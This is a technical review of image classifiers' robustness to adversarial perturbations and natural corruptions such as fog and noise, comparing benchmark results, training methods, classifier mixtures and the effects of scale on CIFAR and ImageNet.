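No theorem rules out a network that is robust to both attacks and corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Such a network would need high clean accuracy, high corruption accuracy and high adversarial accuracy at a stated budget. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for "high", but the records on CIFAR-10 give a sense of what is possible. On RobustBench's separate leaderboards, the best corruption accuracy is 92.8%, and the best adversarial accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is 73.7%. An ordinary network has 94.8% clean accuracy.

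No listed network comes close to the best results on both corruptions and attacks. Several beat the ordinary network on both, though their clean accuracy is slightly lower.

### Networks with both scores

A few networks appear in both sets of standings. The corruption specialists don't, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) attacked two of them at 8/255 for *OODRobustBench*, a benchmark that extends RobustBench to shifted test images. One is an ensemble from *A Winning Hand* (2021), whose member networks keep only 5% of their weights. The other appears to be Kireev and colleagues' combination of RLAT and AugMix, judging by its architecture and clean accuracy.

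The networks trained at the full budget of 8/255 come from three papers. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) supplied two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 alone and one trained with extra images. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) used the same architecture with extra images and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image over another. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used a smaller network and no extra images.

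| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Clean images | Corruptions | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 73.5 | 0.0 |
| Ensemble of pruned networks | 96.6 | 92.8 | 1.0 |
| RLAT with AugMix | 94.8 | 89.6 | 0.1 |
| Full budget, CIFAR-10 only | 85.3 | 76.4 | 57.1 |
| Full budget, stronger augmentation | 88.7 | 80.1 | 57.8 |
| Full budget, extra images | 91.1 | 81.8 | 65.9 |
| Full budget, extra images and CutMix | 92.2 | 82.8 | 66.6 |

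The network trained with RLAT and AugMix has almost zero accuracy under the standard attack, because Kireev and colleagues chose small training perturbations that worked well for robustness to corruptions.

All four full-budget networks keep about 90% of their clean accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 78% for the ordinary network and 96% for the ensemble. Across the four, accuracy on corruptions has therefore risen with clean accuracy, while the share lost has stayed about the same. At that ratio, even a network with perfect clean accuracy would reach only about 90% on corruptions, which is below the ensemble.

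The network that comes closest to having both kinds of robustness was tested against a weaker attack. It comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation* and was trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Croce and colleagues report that it has 95.7% clean accuracy, 88.2% corruption accuracy and 82.3% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks at that budget. By Bunzel's figures, an ordinary network of a related design has 95.3% clean accuracy, so this one shows no visible loss, though it also had extra training images. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 changes each colour value by only 2.3 levels out of 255. The network would probably do much worse against an attacker allowed to change every value by up to 8 levels.

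The gap is wider on CIFAR-100. In Croce and colleagues' tables, the best model designed for corruptions scores 71.1% on them. The network trained with stronger augmentation scores 57.0% on corruptions and 31.9% under attack, and one trained with extra images scores 56.0% and 36.9%.

On ImageNet, the only network listed for both tests scores lower on corruptions than an ordinary ResNet-50, despite being larger. The network, a wide ResNet-50 from 2020, scores 38.1% under attack at 4/255 and 36.1% on corruptions. The ordinary ResNet-50 scores 39.5% on corruptions.

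Networks with good averages can also do very poorly on fog. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images in the thickest fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly. Three networks from 2019 and 2020, trained against ℓ∞ attacks, classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly.

### OODRobustBench and its shift score

Li and colleagues evaluated 706 attack-robust networks, 187 of them published by others. They tested each network on 15 corruptions at five severities and on four natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs of the same classes. They used the attack MM5 because AutoAttack would have taken too long on so many test sets. MM5 runs about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

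The most attack-robust CIFAR-10 network in the published results had 93.2% clean accuracy, 76.0% accuracy under shift and 70.7% under attack. The ensemble of pruned networks and RLAT with AugMix were both more accurate under shift, at 83.5% and 80.3%.

Li and colleagues calculate these shift scores by averaging the results over corruptions, averaging them separately over the four natural shifts, and taking the mean of the two. Natural shifts make up half of the score, which makes the difference on corruptions look smaller than it is. The network with extra images and CutMix is 8.7 points behind the ensemble on the shift score but 10.0 points behind on corruptions alone.

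Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift well among these networks. For most shifts, a linear fit between the two accounts for more than 90% of the variation. The fit is weaker for noise, fog and contrast, where the networks that depart from the line are mostly the strongest ones.

Miller and colleagues found only a weak relation between clean accuracy and accuracy under Gaussian noise among ordinary networks. Among adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy accounts for about 80% of the variation in accuracy under this noise. Li and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks vary widely in how badly noise affects them, and that adversarial training reduces the damage and therefore the variation. Clean accuracy is thus more useful for choosing among adversarially trained networks than among ordinary ones, but this doesn't mean that adversarially trained networks outperform those trained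 for corruptions.

### Attacks on images that are already corrupted

A network could do well on foggy images and on attacked images but fail when someone attacks a foggy image. Testing on attacked foggy images is therefore stricter than testing on each kind separately, and it matters for a camera that an attacker might target in bad weather.

The CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks lost an average of 18 percentage points of adversarial accuracy under the combined shifts. They lost 30 points in fog and 32 under reduced contrast, the two corruptions where adversarial training also does the most harm when there is no attack. For the network most robust to attacks, accuracy under attack fell from 70.7% on the original test images to 44.4% on shifted ones.

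Li and colleagues write that networks with higher adversarial accuracy lose more of it under shift, which they interpret as diminishing returns. In their main comparison, the strongest network did lose more in percentage points. It lost 26 points, while the weakest lost 18, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. But the strongest lost a smaller share of its initial accuracy, 37% compared with 42%. Gains on the standard test have carried over to shifted images, though they are smaller there.

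Some networks lose far more adversarial accuracy than average when images are noisy. One network was trained with helper-based adversarial training, a method meant to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Its adversarial accuracy was 60.9% on the original images but fell by 46 points, to about 15%, in Gaussian noise, while the average network lost 9 points. Vision transformers from one paper and networks trained with AutoAugment had the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues do not explain these failures. The results show that a network that resists attacks on clean images may not resist them on noisy ones.

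Li and colleagues also used the trend lines to estimate how far present methods could go. A network with perfect adversarial accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images would have about 66% on shifted ones, and the figure for ImageNet is 43%. A 10-point gain on the original ImageNet images brings a gain of only about 1 point on foggy ones. The 66% and 43% ceilings are rough because they extend the lines far beyond any existing network, but the shallow slope for fog is based on existing networks.

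### Losses and augmentations that aim at both

The most direct approach puts both goals into one training loss. *RobustAugMix*, described in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025), takes AugMix's penalty for inconsistent predictions and replaces one of the altered copies with an attacked image:

$$\min_\theta\; E_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(g(x)),\,f_\theta(x+\delta^*)\big)\Big].$$

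Here $f_\theta$ gives the predicted class probabilities, $g(x)$ is the AugMix copy, and $\delta^*$ is a perturbation, usually computed with PGD. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the three predictions agree and grows as they diverge. $\lambda$ sets the weight of agreement relative to accuracy on the clean image.

On X-ray images, the method kept clean accuracy high and remained robust to noise and attacks, but it lost some adversarial accuracy. This is expected from the loss, which uses the correct label only with the clean image. The attacked image affects training only by pulling the predictions together, so training with a small $\lambda$ can favour clean accuracy.

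MSD+REx, a method with a more elaborate loss, did worse than plain adversarial training in Li and colleagues' tests. It trains against several types of attack and treats each type as a separate environment in which the network should do equally well. It had 78.0% clean accuracy, 59.9% under distribution shift and 43.3% under ℓ∞ attack, while the same architecture with ordinary PGD training had 83.4%, 64.6% and 49.4%. Li and colleagues still consider the combination promising and suggest treating different groups of data, not different attacks, as the environments.

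Changing the attack used in training can improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. A network trained against adversarial recolouring had 78.0% accuracy under shift, more than the strongest ℓ∞-trained network, but only 8.5% under ℓ∞ attack.

Adding augmentation to full-budget training has worked better. In the table, the 2022 network with stronger augmentation beats the 2020 network trained on CIFAR-10 alone by 3.4 points on clean images, 3.7 on corruptions and 0.7 under attack, even though it is smaller. On CIFAR-100, the same comparison gives gains of 7.9, 7.5 and 1.8 points. The two papers' training methods also differ in other ways, so augmentation may not account for all of the gains.

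CutMix seems to add less when extra images are available. The two large networks trained with extra images differ by about 1 point on each score.

Li and colleagues found that stronger augmentation raised adversarial accuracy on shifted images, but usually by less than the trend line predicted from its gain on the original images. The exception was TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen operation to each image.

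Separate normalization layers, as in AdvProp, are less suited to achieving both kinds of robustness. AdvProp's corruption scores come from its layers for clean images. Switching to the layers for attacked images might improve adversarial accuracy, but the two scores would then come from different configurations of the network. Whoever deploys the network doesn't know in advance whether someone has tampered with an image, so both scores have to come from the same configuration.

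### Mixing a robust classifier with an accurate one

Another approach trains two networks for different purposes and mixes their predicted probabilities:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\mathrm{acc}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\mathrm{rob}}(x).$$

The accurate network supplies $p_{\mathrm{acc}}$, the attack-robust network supplies $p_{\mathrm{rob}}$, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the robust one.

Suppose an attack makes the accurate network assign probability 1 to a wrong class. The mixture is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for that wrong class by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This lead must exceed 0.25 when $\alpha$ is 0.8, but it must exceed 1 when $\alpha$ is 0.5, which is impossible, so the accurate network can then determine the mixture's answer whatever the robust network outputs.

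*Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) combined two ResNet-18s and ran PGD on the whole mixture. As $\alpha$ passed 0.5, accuracy under attack jumped from nearly zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone.

The mixture can keep the accurate network's advantage on clean images because robust classifiers are much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports this pattern and finds that it holds even when the right answers are on attacked images and the wrong ones are on clean images. The accurate network can therefore correct many of the robust network's low-confidence mistakes without overruling its confident correct answers. *MixedNUTS* widens the difference in confidence by transforming the outputs, without training either network further.

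*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) instead trains a third network to choose $\alpha$ for each image. Compared with the robust network alone, this raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 75.2% to 85.2% but lowered adversarial accuracy from 42.7% to 38.7%. *MixedNUTS* has higher adversarial accuracy (41.8%) but lower clean accuracy (83.1%) in RobustBench's standings.

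Li and colleagues also tested adaptive smoothing on shifted CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 79.0%, 3 points above the most attack-robust single network and 4.5 points below the ensemble of pruned networks. Under attack, its accuracy on shifted images was 43.3%, about a point below the single network's.

Some of the improvement under shift may come from the accurate half, a ResNet-152 pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and fine-tuned for CIFAR-10 itself. An obvious experiment would be to replace it with a model specialized for corruptions, although the mixture might still fail on foggy images if fog makes the robust half confidently wrong.

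### Attacks suited to the defence

High adversarial accuracy is weak evidence of robustness if the attack was poorly suited to the defence. Croce and colleagues try to avoid this problem by excluding defences that add randomness, run an optimization for each image or give attackers zero gradients. They also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has found for it.

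For plain adversarially trained networks, these extra attacks hardly matter. The network with extra images and CutMix went from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56%.

They matter much more for operations added to a finished network. *MeanSparse* (2024) reduces small variations in a trained network's features, and one version scored 75.3% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which would have been the record. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients cut this to 73.1%, below the original network's 73.7%. The same happened to a second CIFAR-10 version and to one on CIFAR-100. Bunzel (July 2026) still gives the 75.3% figure and calls that model the most robust.

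The mixtures have held up better. An adaptive version of AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of *MixedNUTS* on CIFAR-10 only from 70.1% to 69.7%. But the choice of attack matters here too, since adaptive smoothing scored 69.5% under Li and colleagues' faster attack and 68.1% under AutoAttack.

Some recent work that tests both kinds of robustness uses weaker attacks. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) tests one model on CIFAR-10-C and against two gradient attacks, PGD and the single-step FGSM. Under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, its refined model had 50.1% accuracy and its baseline had 22.0%. RobustBench's ordinary network has 0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so the baseline's 22.0% suggests that FGSM missed many errors. The refined model's 50.1% is not comparable with the adversarial accuracies in the table.

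### Whether the gap is closing

Attack-robust networks have been catching up on shifted images. In Li and colleagues' results, accuracy under shift is 73.2% for the 2020 network with extra images, 74.8% for the 2021 network with CutMix, 76.0% for the most attack-robust single network (from 2023), and 79.0% for adaptive smoothing. The 2021 ensemble scores 83.5%, so its lead has shrunk from about 10 points to 4.5.

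Progress on corruptions alone is harder to follow, because the newest entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 corruption leaderboard date from 2022 and do not include the networks most robust to attacks. The network that currently ranks first against attacks, from 2024, has 93.7% clean accuracy. If it keeps 90% of that accuracy on corrupted images, as the earlier networks do, its corruption accuracy would be about 84%.

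Models specialized for corruption robustness have also improved a little further. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. They trained their models on a mixture of real and computer-generated images, some redrawn in the style of paintings.

Their generated images come from the same collection that other researchers had used to improve adversarial training. Siedel and colleagues point out that all the top attack-robust networks in RobustBench use generated data, while the top corruption-robust networks had relied on rule-based augmentation. Both lines of research now use generated images, but Siedel and colleagues' method doesn't train on adversarial examples, and the corruption-robust networks that Li and colleagues attacked had at most 1% adversarial accuracy.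 So far the gap has narrowed only because attack-robust networks have become better at handling corruptions, mostly through higher clean accuracy.

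## Whether larger data, pretraining and vision transformers remove the tradeoff

Most of the adversarially trained networks tested on corruptions are small by current standards, and many were trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The conflict between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions might come from too little data or capacity, and might disappear with more of both. Some results support this. The attack-robust networks that do best on corrupted images had extra training images, and Tramèr and Boneh's experiments with two attacks also suggested a shortage of data.

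To confirm that scale removes the tradeoff, researchers would have to compare two large networks with the same architecture, images and training recipe, only one of them trained adversarially. The adversarially trained network would have to do at least as well as the other on every type of corruption, including fog and loss of contrast. A high score for a large adversarially trained network is not enough, because ordinary networks also improve with scale.

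### What scale does for ordinary networks

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested the models on colour shifts, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric mask, replaced backgrounds, a set of artistic renditions and ImageNet-C. For ImageNet-C, they drew 100,000 images at each severity from 19 types of corruption. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, none of the tests used an algorithm to search for the changes that would most mislead each model.

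Their percentages are "attack success rates", the share of images a model first classifies correctly but gets wrong after the alteration. This rate is close to one minus the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy, so it does not reflect differences in clean accuracy. The headline figures average the six kinds of test equally, only one of which is ImageNet-C.

A tenfold increase in training images was associated with a rate 3.2 points lower, and a tenfold increase in model size with a rate 13.4 points lower. But larger models were usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to 0.5 points, while the effect of model size fell only to 12.5. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. DINOv2-G, which had the lowest rate at 10.3%, was trained on 142 million curated images, and models trained on about 155 times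 as many did no better.

The 36 models differ in many ways besides data, so comparing models within one family is more informative. Fine-tuning for one version of BEiTv2, a vision transformer, included ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, while fine-tuning for another version did not. The extra data lowered the rate on the most severe ImageNet-C images from 36.2% to 31.1%.

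These results don't test the tradeoff, because none of the 36 models was adversarially trained in the min-max sense. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned three ResNet-50s on what they call adversarial examples, but these were images with preset geometric masks. The fine-tuned networks generalised to masks of new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to new colours.

Ordinary pretraining can bring very large gains. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 ImageNet models. Without adversarial training, pretraining on ImageNet-21K lowered the mCE of ViT-L, a large vision transformer, from 64.6 to 34.7, and that of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, from 44.6 to 36.3.

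Pretraining helps much less against attacks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested convolutional networks pretrained on datasets far larger than ImageNet. These networks resisted attacks no better than networks trained on ImageNet alone, and sometimes worse.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained transformer on blur or noise

Pretraining also doesn't make a network learn general robustness from one corruption. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, and gains on blur and noise did not carry over to each other. Each round of fine-tuning used 10,000 corrupted images. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 64.9% to 72.5% after fine-tuning on mild blur and to 75.3% after strong blur. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so this training avoided the drawbacks of adversarial training, but it also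 lacked the wider benefits.

The study also looked for the cause of the gain inside the network by applying the final classifier to each layer's output, to see what the network would have predicted at that point. After fine-tuning, the right class emerged at an earlier layer, more clearly for blur than for noise. Fine-tuning on blur also made the network's distribution of attention over blurred images more similar to its distribution over clean ones.

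The features seem to have changed less. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which express a network's internal activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary. They then measured how similar the entries used for a clean image were to those used for its blurred copy. Fine-tuning barely changed this similarity. That would fit the failure to transfer, since a network that has not learned more stable features is unlikely to improve on an unfamiliar corruption. The measure is indirect, though, because the dictionary entries could have changed without altering the similarity.

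In *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*, Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos (2026) accept this specialization and train a separate network for each distortion. One copy of a pretrained transformer processes a clean image, and another learns to produce the same internal features from a distorted version. In most of their settings, this gave higher accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning on the distorted images.

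### Ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network

Liu and colleagues come closest to the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. They adversarially trained several architectures on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and three PGD steps, and compared them with ordinary versions. They report ImageNet-C results as 100 minus the mCE, but the table converts these back to mCE, so lower is better. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and Swin computes attention within small windows of the image. The last column gives the adversarially trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, measured on 1,000 images.

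| | Clean accuracy, ordinary (%) | Clean accuracy, adversarial (%) | mCE, ordinary | mCE, adversarial | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 84.7 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 75.6 | 46.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.2 | 76.1 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 54.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.3 | 78.1 | 44.6 | 59.3 | 60.1 |
| Swin-S | 83.2 | 75.8 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
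| Swin-B | 83.4 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| ViT-S | 74.4 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 43.7 |
| ViT-B | 75.8 | 73.4 | 65.7 | 63.4 | 49.7 |

Larger networks did better on every measure within the ResNet, ConvNeXt and Swin families, with or without adversarial training. But the increase in corruption error from adversarial training did not consistently shrink with size. For ConvNeXt, mCE rose by 14.0 points in the small version, 14.4 in the medium one and 14.7 in the large one. For ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, it rose by 8.0, 9.0 and 6.3 points. Swin's increase fell from 8.0 points in the smaller version to 6.3 in the larger one, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

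A large adversarially trained network can still beat a smaller or older ordinary one on corruptions. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L has about the same clean accuracy as the ordinary ResNet-152, and its mCE is 10 points lower. Replacing an old ResNet with it would improve robustness to both corruptions and attacks, though switching to an ordinary ConvNeXt-L would improve corruption robustness far more.

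ViT-B is the only exception. Liu and colleagues suggest that vision transformers overfit easily because they have few built-in assumptions about images, and that adversarial examples help by acting as data augmentation. This is plausible, although ViT-S has the same design and got worse. The normally trained ViT-B is also a weak baseline. When the same architecture was pretrained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet images, it reached 83.6% clean accuracy and an mCE of 50.6 without adversarial training, far better than the adversarially trained version's mCE of 63.4. Pyramid adversarial training is stronger evidence that transformers can benefit, though it doesn't use the usual pixel attack.

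Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop in accuracy on corrupted images, at least for ConvNeXt. mCE is scaled by AlexNet's errors, which average about 79% on ImageNet-C, so one point of mCE corresponds to roughly 0.8 points of accuracy. By that estimate, adversarial training lowered ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by about 12 points on corrupted images and 6 on clean ones. Swin-B lost about 5 points on corrupted images and 7 on clean ones.

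These are averages over corruption types, so we can't tell from them whether the large networks lost accuracy mainly on fog and contrast, as small ones do. One hint is that accuracy fell more slowly at high severities in the adversarially trained networks than in the ordinary ones, which fits Kireev and colleagues' results on ImageNet-100.

The other hint comes from a test of which frequencies the networks need. For each correctly classified image, Liu and colleagues found the narrowest low-pass filter that kept the classification correct. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered the average bandwidth from 32.1 to 22.8 for ResNet-50, from 28.5 to 21.3 for ViT-B, and from 28.1 to 21.6 for Swin-B. So transformers also shift towards coarse structure, a shift that in small networks often accompanies lower accuracy on fog.

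Liu and colleagues call the tradeoff "inherent" for a given architecture. One main training budget is too little evidence for that, especially when it is well above the small budgets that have helped with corruptions. Also, most of the ordinary networks were published models, and some had better training recipes. For instance, the ordinary Wide ResNet-50 was 3 points more accurate than ResNet-152, a network of similar size. The 22-point mCE gap between the ordinary and adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50 is therefore probably due to the recipe as well as adversarial training.

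### Architecture and training recipe

Researchers have disagreed about whether transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks, partly because their comparisons changed the training recipe along with the architecture. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Swin-S trained with no extra techniques had 48.7% accuracy under attack. Adding random augmentation, blended pairs of images, softened labels and weights averaged over training raised this to 55.6%. That 6.9-point gain is about five times the 1.3-point difference between the final Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S.

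A training recipe can also suit one architecture and harm another. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the strong augmentation common in ordinary training worked well for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 but poorly for XCiT, a transformer that computes attention between feature channels. Testing XCiT with only that recipe would wrongly suggest that transformers are unsuited to adversarial training. But strong augmentation brought most of the improvement for Swin-S, another transformer, so avoiding it does not help all transformers.

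Small changes to the architecture matter too. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXts. Replacing the first step, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions markedly improved resistance to attacks.

Transformers and convolutional networks perform similarly after adversarial training with similar modern recipes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the transformer Swin-B had 57.3% accuracy under attack and an mCE of 60.7, while the convolutional ConvNeXt-B had 56.8% and 61.2. With ordinary training, their mCEs were much further apart, at 54.4 for Swin-B and 46.8 for ConvNeXt-B, so adversarial training eliminated ConvNeXt-B's advantage on corruptions. Liu and colleagues credit modern design choices that both kinds of network share, such as larger filters and fewer normalization layers, more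 than attention.

Which architecture is more robust to attacks may also depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained vision transformers and ConvNeXts with the same two-stage method. With ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-B had 54.2% accuracy under a PGD attack and ViT-B had 52.5%. With 400 million more images and larger networks, ViT-L had 62.2% and ConvNeXt-L had 58.5%. Data and model size changed together, so either could have caused the reversal. The paper did not test these networks on natural corruptions.

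### Adversarial training on a billion images

Wang and colleagues designed AdvXL to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs, so that it could be used on web-scale data. Most of the training uses images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels or less and attacks of one or two steps. A short second stage uses full-sized images and three-step attacks. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, adding the second stage raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 52.5%.

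Web images have captions instead of class labels, so AdvXL borrows from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. A text encoder that has already learned this task turns each caption into a list of numbers and stays fixed. The image encoder learns to produce a matching list from an attacked image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \sum_{(I,T)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(I+\delta),\,g(T)\big).$$

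Here $I$ is an image, $T$ is its caption, $f_\theta$ is the image encoder and $g$ is the fixed text encoder. The loss $L$ is low when an image matches its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch.

The table shows how accuracy changed with model size and data. The attack is PGD with 20 steps at 4/255, and every network was also trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
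|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 73.0 | 52.5 |
| ViT-L | None | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-H | None | 76.5 | 54.9 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, same training length | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 77.2 | 58.3 |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K, longer training | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| ViT-L | 400 million web images | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | About 1.3 billion web images | 83.3 | 68.2 |

When trained on ImageNet alone, ViT-H was only 0.2 points more accurate under attack than ViT-L. With ImageNet-21K and longer training, the gap was 2.2 points, so a larger network seems to need more data to become more robust. More varied images helped ViT-L even when the total number of training samples stayed the same.

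The largest network, a ViT-g with a billion parameters, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from a previous best of 59.6%. It was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also raised the best accuracy for networks trained this way from 56.2% to 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks and from 33.8% to 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks. Scale therefore weakens one conflict seen in smaller networks, between robustness to different kinds of pixel attack.

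The extra images seem to help most when they are used in the adversarial training itself. Liu and colleagues started adversarial training from a Swin-B that had standard pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Training went faster, but accuracy under attack ended at 57.4%, compared with 57.3% from a random start. A ViT-B that started from CLIP's image encoder reached 42.8%, compared with 49.7% from a random start. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to separating the image encoder from CLIP's text encoder, which forced the network to relearn its features. AdvXL keeps a text encoder but trains its image encoder from scratch, so its success is not evidence for or against that explanation.

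Large datasets bring their own problems. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* that earlier attempts to add computer-generated images on ImageNet brought limited improvements. In their own experiments, the loss began to oscillate and the network overfitted to the training attacks, so they had to develop ways to control both problems.

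The AdvXL results don't show whether scale removes the tradeoff for corruptions, because Wang and colleagues report no ImageNet-C scores and no ordinary network with the same data and architecture. The ViT-g probably handles corruptions better than the adversarially trained networks in Liu and colleagues' table, given its much higher clean accuracy. But adversarial training still seems to lower clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues' ordinary ViT-L reached 85.8% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, with less than a third of the ViT-g's parameters and about a hundredth as many images.

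On present evidence, scale raises nearly every score but leaves most of the gap in corruption accuracy between adversarially and normally trained networks, at least up to about 200 million parameters, the largest size for which matched results exist. The adversarially trained networks in those comparisons used a perturbation budget chosen for resisting attacks. *RobustART* (2021) found that mild adversarial training, with a budget of 0.5/255, raised the clean accuracy of transformers and lowered that of convolutional networks. If adversarial training can avoid lowering accuracy on corruptions, it is most likely to do so in a large transformer trained with a small budget, though that network would probably be less resistant to attacks at 4/255.

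## Sketches, renditions, re-collected test sets and changed backgrounds

Simulated fog and noise degrade an image but don't change the object, its pose or its surroundings. Deployed models also process images with natural shifts, where the pictures themselves differ from those in the training set, such as a drawing of a dog or a chair lying on its side on a bed. Adversarial training has mostly failed to raise accuracy on such images, with renditions as a partial exception, and it can make a network rely more on the background.

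### What changes in each test set

Of these test sets, ImageNet-V2 differs least from ImageNet. Its makers repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to gather 10,000 new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. Models are less accurate on the new photographs, though people do about equally well on both sets. Laugros and colleagues attribute the models' drop in accuracy to statistical biases in how the makers selected images.

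ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch replace photographs with other kinds of pictures. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) describes ImageNet-R as 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch as 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes. The renditions include paintings and sculptures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses both sets along with ImageNet-V2, and treats ImageNet-Sketch as a strong shift in style and ImageNet-V2 as a test of changes in sampling.

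ObjectNet consists of photographs of household objects that workers took in their own homes, with unusual rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. Miller and colleagues list changes in lighting as well. ObjectNet's classes overlap with 113 of ImageNet's.

### Results on re-collected photographs

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models on natural and artificial shifts. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the shifted data lies above the trend for ordinary models of equal clean accuracy. On ImageNet-V2, ordinary models follow this trend almost exactly, so even small departures are measurable.

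| | Clean accuracy (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | −0.8 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 62.4 | +0.5 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 47.9 | +1.4 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment | 84.3 | +0.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AutoAugment and AdvProp | 85.1 | +0.7 |

The adversarially trained ResNet-50s do slightly better than would be expected from their clean accuracy, but this does not make up for the 14 or 28 points of clean accuracy they lose. The smaller of the two advantages, 0.5 points, is barely larger than the 0.4-point difference in effective robustness between two ordinary ResNet-50s in the same study. AdvProp improves both columns, but only by fractions of a point.

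Robustness to attacks hardly predicts robustness to new photographs. Among non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness to attacks and effective robustness to new photographs was −0.04 on ImageNet-V2 and −0.19 on ObjectNet. Li and colleagues' later tests of attack-robust networks are consistent with this, since clean accuracy explained most of the variation under most shifts.

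Laugros and colleagues report a much closer link between artificial and natural shifts than Taori and colleagues do. They built test suites from several families of artificial corruption and compared 21 models. Robustness to their largest and most varied suites had an average correlation of 0.79 with robustness on ImageNet-V2 and 0.80 with robustness on ObjectNet. The corresponding correlations for average corruption robustness in Taori and colleagues' results are 0.25 and 0.06.

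Much of the difference probably comes from how robustness was scored. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which they consider valid only for models with similar clean accuracy. They write that their models meet this condition, but the set includes both a ResNet-18 and a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on a huge collection of weakly labelled images. Such models have about 70% and 84% clean accuracy, according to Taori and colleagues' figures. A better classifier can have smaller drops on both kinds of test for that reason alone.

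### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarially trained models did much better on a test that resembles an attack. A classifier may label one video frame correctly but mislabel another from the same moment that looks nearly identical to a person. For each chosen frame, Taori and colleagues tested the model on up to 20 similar nearby frames and counted it as wrong if it misclassified any of them. Like an adversarial test, this takes the worst result among small changes, although nobody designed those changes to fool the model.

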